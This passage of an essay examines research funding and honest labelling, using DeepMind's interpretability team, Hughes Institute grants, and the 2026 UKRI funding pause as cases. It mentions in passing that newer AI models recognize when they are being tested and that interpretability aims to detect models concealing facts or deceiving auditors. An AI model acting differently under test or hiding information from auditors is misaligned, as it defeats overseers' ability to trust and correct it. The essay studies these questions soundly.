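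Some critics thought the pragmatic approach was now the one with a misleading label. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* discusses tools that read a model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Such a tool might score well on some tasks even if it reports that a model was thinking about being tested when nothing in the activations indicates this. The essay therefore urges researchers to be honest about whether they are trying to understand the model or to improve a score. A group that is trying to improve a score but says it is trying to understand the model has relabelled its work, in the same sense as in other fields.

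Some researchers still supported the ambitious goal. Within days of the team's announcement, another researcher had published a defence of it, and Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* argues that people can build frontier systems they understand. Goodfire is a company founded on that hope, so it has a commercial reason to make this argument. A post from January 2026 shows how distant the goal still is. It introduced AlgZoo, a collection of models that nobody had yet interpreted, although each has fewer than 1,500 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), compared with billions in a chatbot.

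By November 2026 the field had not settled on either pragmatic or ambitious interpretability. Barez and colleagues describe them as two of six orientations in the field, each with its own assumptions and trade-offs. They still list as open problems whether success on proxy tasks carries over to what researchers care about, and when safety requires understanding mechanisms at all.

### Was there a gap?

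The DeepMind team said it was trying to reverse-engineer networks, and it did that research, working on autoencoders and publishing the results. If there was a gap, it was between the research and the safety purpose that justified it.

One hypothesis is that researchers sincerely meant to improve safety but their plan failed. Nanda describes an older theory of change in which researchers would understand a model so completely that they could be certain it contained no deception. Someone can believe in such a plan, work hard on it and be wrong without being dishonest. The other hypothesis is decoupling, in which researchers mainly enjoyed the puzzle and kept the safety purpose as a justification that had little influence on their work.

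The way the work ended favours the sincere explanation. The team dropped the technique after poor results on practical tasks and publicly explained why. If the safety purpose had been only a façade, those results would have given the team no reason to stop, since the puzzle was as interesting as before. But the purpose was slow to influence the work. The team spent months improving a score with no clear connection to safety, and it admits that interpretability researchers, itself included, are biased towards fancy and intellectually satisfying methods. In Weick's terms, the purpose and the research were loosely coupled. Plans from early 2024 would help settle the matter, especially if they specified what result would count against autoencoders.

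The same conclusion may not hold for other groups. The team believes that most interpretability researchers favour curiosity-driven science, and Barez and colleagues write that concern about safety motivates many of the field's studies. That concern may have shaped some of those studies and may appear only in the opening paragraph of others. One way to tell them apart is to ask a group which of its last ten projects it would have done differently if it had no interest in safety.

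### Did the safety purpose protect anything?

The team says that Google gives it a lot of autonomy. If so, it had no need to use a safety purpose as cover for its research. By its own account, it changed course mostly because of evidence, and funders' changing priorities played no part. Its results with autoencoders had been disappointing, and newer models had begun to show behaviour, such as recognizing tests, that researchers could previously only speculate about.

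Researchers are not the best judges of their own autonomy, as the case of physicists funded by defence money showed. Some of the methods the team now favours, such as misuse monitors that are cheap to run, would also be useful to a company that sells AI. The team points out that people outside the AI companies had argued for a similar approach. That makes pressure from Google a less likely explanation for the team's choice of methods, but doesn't rule it out.

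The team's freedom had some benefits. Years of looking inside models gave interpretability researchers skills that they now apply to urgent problems, and the work on Sonnet began when someone wondered what would happen if the model treated its situation as real use. But the method that succeeded needed only two prompts, so its success is weak evidence that the long effort on autoencoders was necessary. The same freedom also allowed Nanda to spend months learning little. Exploring for two weeks at a time would have limited the time lost, but it would have risked ending a project like Lindsey's too soon.

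### Was a funder misled?

Nothing in the team's account suggests that Google believed something false about the research. The research's weaknesses were also easy to discover, which was one of the tests for whether a gap misleads a funder. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* had argued against the field's safety rationale well before the change of course. *interpretability will not reliably find deceptive ai* acknowledged that the methods could not give high confidence but defended them as one safeguard among several.

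Outside donors' position may have been different if applicants promised that autoencoders would help auditors notice deception, rather than saying that they might. The public argument includes no grant applications, so we can't tell from it how many groups made such promises.

### Did the field misjudge its progress?

The evidence is strongest here. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, says mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Many of them therefore joined when reverse-engineering was the main goal and autoencoder scores were improving. A newcomer who judged the field by those scores would have thought it was getting steadily closer to understanding models, even though one of the teams producing the scores could not say what they meant.

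Critics of the dominant approach, though, published their objections on the same forums that newcomers read. In Cold War oceanography, by contrast, secrecy kept even senior scientists from knowing what data existed. The interpretability researchers could read the objections but, if Hendrycks is right, gave them too little weight because they admired the people leading the work.

Researchers could make the same error with proxy tasks if they keep improving their scores without checking whether the tasks still resemble the problem. The team's rule is to adjust or replace a proxy task once it stops tracking the goal. Anyone judging a group that follows this approach can ask which proxy tasks it has dropped for that reason and how well it was scoring on them at the time.

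## Choosing how to protect open-ended research

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind could drop its main method without asking an outside funder. A group that depends on grants has to arrange that freedom itself. It has five main options, some of which it can combine.

| Choice | What it costs | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect the work to the funder's topic | Most of the time for the original question, plus new equipment and training | The group never gets back to its question |
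| Relabel the work | Effort spent keeping up the description, and the funder's trust if the description is false | The funder finds out, or the label falls from favour |
| Declare an exploratory share | The rest of the grant goes to the funder's topic | Reviewers prefer a more focused rival, or deadlines eat up the exploratory time |
| Seek unrestricted or person-based funding | Years spent building a record that will impress the judges | There are few awards, and most groups never get one |
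| Spread income over several funders | Time spent on applications and reports | The funders cut back together, or each insists on its own topic |

Redirecting research toward a funder's priorities is honest and can be temporary. Scientists who won the NIH's targeted grants at first worked closer to the agency's chosen topic than applicants who lost, but the difference was gone after four to five years. A change of that length suits someone with a permanent post and a question that can wait, but it may use up a junior researcher's whole contract.

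A group declares an exploratory share by stating in its proposal that a fixed part of the money will pay for questions the funder didn't ask about. It can then truthfully record the time it spends on them. The share needs some protection, such as one scientist who works on nothing else, because any delay in the promised work will otherwise use it up. Short time limits, like those the DeepMind team sets for exploratory projects, would give a cautious funder something to check.

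### Fifteen researcher-years

Suppose the plant biology laboratory asks a foundation to pay three scientists for five years, a total of 15 researcher-years. The scientists still want to know how roots sense water, but the foundation has a programme on climate-proof crops and would like them to test wheat.

If the laboratory redirects its work, the scientists can fit 4.5 years of root research around the wheat trials. If it openly asks to spend 40% of the grant on roots and the foundation agrees, they get 6 years. They could also call the root research "climate-proof crops" and spend all 15 years on it. That carries a 15% risk that the foundation discovers what they are doing, and a 25% risk that the climate label falls from favour, as it did for the USDA's soil-free plants. Either event would end the grant and, to keep the sum simple, leave the laboratory with nothing. If the risks are independent,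 the expected amount of root research is:

15 × 0.85 × 0.75 ≈ 9.6 researcher-years

A laboratory that cares only about its own question should therefore relabel. But exposure could also hurt other groups, because the foundation might start demanding detailed timesheets from everyone it funds. If it supports 50 groups of the same size and the paperwork takes 4% of their time, they lose 50 × 15 × 0.04, or 30 researcher-years. A 15% chance of that loss is an expected loss of 4.5 researcher-years, which cuts the net benefit of relabelling to about 5.1 researcher-years.

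| Choice | Expected years on roots | Expected loss to other groups | Net | Years on wheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Relabel | 9.6 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 0 |
| Declare a share | 6 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Relabelling and declaring are equally good if exposure would make other groups lose about 24 researcher-years, because the expected loss then cancels relabelling's 3.6-year advantage.

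A small change in the risk of exposure reverses the result. If the risk is 10% instead of 15%, the laboratory gains about 10.1 years from relabelling and the others lose 3, so the net gain is 7.1 years and relabelling is the better choice. Few researchers could say whether their own risk is 10% or 15%, and anyone who wants to relabel has a motive to pick the lower figure.

The open proposal's 6 years are not guaranteed either. If being open lowered the laboratory's chance of winning the grant by more than about a sixth, the open proposal would no longer be the better choice. The foundation might also close its whole crop programme when climate stops being a priority. The open proposal would then face the same 25% risk, which would cut its 6 years to 4.5.

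None of these sums includes the foundation's interests. The foundation gets 9 years of wheat trials from the open proposal and none from the relabelled one. If it would have refused to pay for root research, the laboratory isn't entitled to its money, even if the total is favourable.

### Funding people instead of projects

Scientists whose funder doesn't specify a topic don't need to relabel their research to fit one. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American nonprofit, takes this approach, saying it funds "people, not projects". *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared its investigators with similar scientists who depended on NIH grants.

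Azoulay and colleagues begin with Capecchi, and their version helps to reconcile the conflicting accounts of his grant. They write that the NIH funded his application but strongly recommended that he drop gene targeting, and that he put almost all his effort into it anyway. Capecchi later wrote that without strong data in time, "our NIH funding would have come to an abrupt end". A Hughes investigator could have taken the same risk without going against anyone's advice.

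In the mid-1990s, when the institute appointed the investigators in the study, researchers needed a nomination from their university, and each university had only a few places. Appointments usually lasted five years, and the first review was lenient. An investigator who lost the post received money for two more years. An NIH project grant typically lasted three to five years, paid for experiments planned well in advance, and stopped if the agency declined to renew it.

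Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. The prizes were too small to fund a laboratory, so the winners still needed other grants, mostly from the NIH. Azoulay and colleagues excluded people with no close counterpart in the other group, leaving 69 investigators and 348 prizewinners. They then gave more weight to the prizewinners who had most resembled the investigators beforehand and compared how each group's output changed.

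By this estimate, a Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% in their year by 97%. The investigators also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. Being better scientists would explain more successes but not more failures, so the increase in both suggests that the investigators were taking bigger risks. The evidence on failure is weaker, because it compares the two groups only after the appointments and omits experiments that never became papers. When Azoulay and colleagues counted papers in the bottom quarter by citations, they found no statistically clear difference.

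The two groups published at similar rates for the first three years, and the investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years. A funder that judged the investigators at three years would have concluded that the extra freedom achieved nothing.

The institute did judge its investigators eventually. About 15% lost their posts at the first review and 28% of the rest at the second. How much a scientist had published made no clear difference at the first review but mattered at the second. The institute therefore protected its scientists by postponing judgement. An ordinary funder could do the same for a few of its grants.

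The study can't show that the same terms would work for everyone. The institute did not appoint people at random, and its judges may have been good at spotting scientists who were about to do something original. Weighting corrects only for differences that appear in the records. Hughes investigators also had much larger budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than the NIH's scientists. They were an elite group who received detailed criticism from eminent reviewers, who are in limited supply.

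Scientists who lose a person-based award may also struggle to return to project grants. When Hughes investigators applied for NIH grants, review panels gave them worse scores than they gave the prizewinners. The investigators' ideas may have been riskier, or they may have put less effort into applications they didn't need. Either could make the return to project grants harder.

### Whether longer or larger grants would do

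Most funders could lengthen their grants more easily than they could copy the Hughes institute. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) surveyed 4,175 professors at about 150 American universities to test what longer grants might achieve. They asked each professor to imagine receiving a grant, with a randomly chosen value from $100,000 to $2 million and a length from two to ten years. The professors then chose, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would allow them to make, such as taking more risks or working faster.

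Doubling a grant's length lowered the share of professors who chose to work faster by about four percentage points. Longer grants encouraged risk-taking only among professors with tenure, perhaps because the others expect a decision on their jobs before a risky project could produce results. Larger grants led professors to expand projects they already had. Smaller ones seemed to encourage new directions, but that result was no longer statistically significant once Myers and Tham allowed for the number of comparisons they had made.

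All the effects were small. Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15% to 30% shifted the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

In a second experiment, professors were willing to give up an average of about $50,000 for an extra year, when the typical grant was worth nearly $800,000. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design affects who applies more than what the winners do with it.

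The survey asked about hypothetical money, and what professors say they would do with a windfall may differ from what they do. Only about 3% of the professors who received the survey completed it, although their publications and funding were much like those of the professors who did not.

Myers and Tham's experiment and the Hughes institute study tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Myers and Tham told the professors they could spend the grant on any research project, so their experiment varied money and time but kept freedom constant. The Hughes investigators got more of all three, along with advice and prestige. Freedom to change topic may explain much of the Hughes result, though neither study isolates it. Before paying for longer grants, a funder that wants more exploration could test this by offering some of its existing grants without a fixed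 topic.

A theorist who has one salary to fund and a problem that will take nine years might be happy with a small grant of that length, but such grants hardly exist. Myers and Tham examined more than 222,000 grants to the same universities between 2000 and 2012. Fewer than 1.5% both lasted more than six years and were worth less than $1 million.

### Several funders and the British pause

A group with several funders can survive losing one of them, but it has to write more grant applications. Conix and colleagues cite a study in which researchers at leading American universities spent more than four hours a week writing them. In 2013, applicants to Australia's main medical research funder spent over 500 years of working time competing for about 700 grants. That time cost €41 million in salaries, or 18% of what the grants were worth. A group that wins one application in five has to write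 about 15 to hold three grants.

Having several funders also protects research less than it seems to if one body controls them all. In January 2026, Times Higher Education's *Three UK research councils suspend funding opportunities* reported that Britain's medical, biological and engineering research councils had suspended several of their main funding routes. All three belong to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which was changing how it divides its budget, so a biologist with grants from two of the councils effectively had one funder.

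An update from UKRI (2026) listed seven medical schemes that had closed to new applications, including the standard grant for projects that researchers propose themselves. The Medical Research Council also expected to make fewer awards to people who had already applied. On 4 February the Royal Society of Biology (2026) and its partner organizations wrote to UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, to express "grave concern". On 3 March *Nature* published the editorial *Don't deprioritize curiosity-driven research* (2026).

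UKRI denied that it was doing so. In his *Open letter from Ian Chapman to research and innovation community*, Chapman had written that the public should expect hard choices, but that curiosity-driven research would be protected and could grow. Two weeks later, in *UKRI CEO updates the research community on areas of uncertainty*, Chapman (2026) apologized for the anxiety and said the budget for research that applicants propose themselves would rise from £737 million to £815 million in the next financial year, and to £866 million by 2029–30. Most of that increase comes in the first year. After that the budget grows by about 2% a year, which inflation could easily cancel.

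According to UKRI's *MRC curiosity-driven research reopens with new approach* (2026), the medical council reopened its grants on 7 April, earlier than the summer date it had first given. Dementia Researcher's *MRC Research Grant* (2026) shows that by October, researchers could apply for the main grant at any time of year.

Chapman's figures and the scientists' complaints are compatible, because he was describing four years of spending and they were worried about the next few months. A laboratory can't use money due in 2029 to pay a technician's salary before then. One medical researcher argued in Times Higher Education's *The UKRI grants pause risks forcing out mid-career medical researchers* (2026) that even a short gap endangered people without permanent posts. A reserve covering a few months' salaries would have helped them more than any change of wording. A university could hold such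 a reserve for all its groups without anyone having to mislead a funder.

The pause also gave researchers a reason to relabel their work. While the medical council's curiosity-driven grants were closed, UKRI told applicants that its new priority themes would bring a high level of funding to health research. Researchers who usually relied on the closed grants could sensibly look to those themes instead, and would then be tempted to present open-ended projects as responses to a priority. A separate budget for curiosity-driven research reduces the need to disguise it, but also gives administrators a single budget to suspend.

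The reopened grant makes it harder to spread applications around. UKRI allows a researcher to lead only one application at a time across the medical council's main open schemes. It also refuses uninvited resubmissions of recent applications, including ones that went first to another funder. These rules should reduce the time that applicants and reviewers waste. But a scientist with one good idea now gets fewer chances to find someone who likes it, so where they send it first matters more.

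### Wording that is accurate and can still win

Researchers can avoid most misleading claims in a project proposal by stating separately why they care about the question, what might come of the work, and how likely that is. Proposals often merge these. For example, the invented sentence "Our project will reduce the risk of human extinction by revealing what AI systems conceal" presents a remote possibility as both the purpose of the work and its expected result.

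The same project could be described like this:

> We want to know how language models store facts, mainly because nobody can explain it yet. If we succeed, auditors might be able to check whether a model is concealing facts it has stored, which could help prevent a catastrophe. We think we have roughly a one-in-eight chance of producing a usable auditing method within five years. We are more likely to produce a tested explanation of how models store one kind of fact, and we will publish our data either way.

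The researchers should explain how they arrived at the one-in-eight figure. They might have reasoned that the method has to work on a small model, then on a large one, and that auditors then have to adopt it. If each step has a 50% chance given that the earlier ones succeed, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Listing the steps lets a reviewer who thinks auditors will never use such a method dispute that step, which a bare promise would not. A researcher who can't estimate a step's chance should name the step and say that its chance is unknown.

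A modest chance of success can justify a grant. If a usable auditing method would be worth 20 times what the project costs, a one-in-eight chance of getting it is worth 2.5 times the cost. The applicants can also put the possible benefit first, since starting with what the reader cares about isn't dishonest.

If the researchers' curiosity will affect how they spend the money, the proposal should say so in a sentence such as "When we have to choose, we will run the experiment that explains more, even if another would be more useful to auditors." This will put off some funders, but those funders have the most reason to want to know. If the group plans to divide its time between the funder's topic and its own, it should also state the proportions.

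Applicants who describe their work accurately may still lose to a rival who exaggerates, and they can't fix that alone. A funder could help by asking for the steps and scoring how well applicants reason about them, whatever probability they arrive at. It could also keep the forecasts to compare with results. If 80 projects each claimed a one-in-eight chance and only two succeeded, the funder would know to discount the next such claim. A funder that rewards only the largest promise will lose its honest applicants.

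### Safety work that could make AI more capable

Research described candidly can still do harm, because some AI safety projects could also help companies build more powerful systems. One suggestion is to require a theory of change, an explanation of how the work would prevent a disaster, only from projects that could greatly advance AI capabilities. Competent researchers with other safety projects could then follow their curiosity without providing one.

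Biology offers a partial precedent. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* describes a 2024 American policy that recommended reviewing the risks and benefits of computer models that directly enable the design of dangerous pathogens or toxins. The policy's recommendation covered only this fairly specific category, so nobody had to justify an ordinary model of a cell in the same way. The review was voluntary, and in May 2025 an executive order called for the policy to be revised or replaced.

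That line is harder to draw in AI. Interpretability researchers who wanted to understand image classifiers ended up improving them, and training on human feedback began as alignment research before it helped make chatbots sell. Curiosity-driven work is especially hard to sort in advance because the people doing it don't know what they will find. A funder could reduce the problem by asking which side of the line the work falls on before awarding the grant, and again before publication, when the group would at least know what it had found.

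The rule would also give researchers a new reason to relabel their work. If the label "capabilities" brings extra paperwork, applicants will call the same experiment "understanding". The funder should therefore base its decision on what the group will do. It could ask an engineer with no stake in the grant whether the project trains models to perform better, or whether an AI company could use the result to improve a product.

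Requiring a theory of change won't help if funders accept any plausible story, and Ngo's main complaint is that people can invent one for almost any project. The funder would have to ask which factual claims the argument depends on and what the group will do if they turn out to be false. If a group says its work is safe to publish because a chip shortage will slow companies down, it should name the level of chip production at which it would stop publishing, and someone outside the group should check production against that level each year.

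With those conditions, the proposal is better than either general rule. Requiring a theory of change for every project forces researchers with harmless questions to invent one, while never requiring one may leave donors paying to speed up the technology they fear. Some harmful projects would still get through because nobody recognized them in time, so a funder that adopts the rule should also pay researchers for results they choose, with good reason, not to publish.
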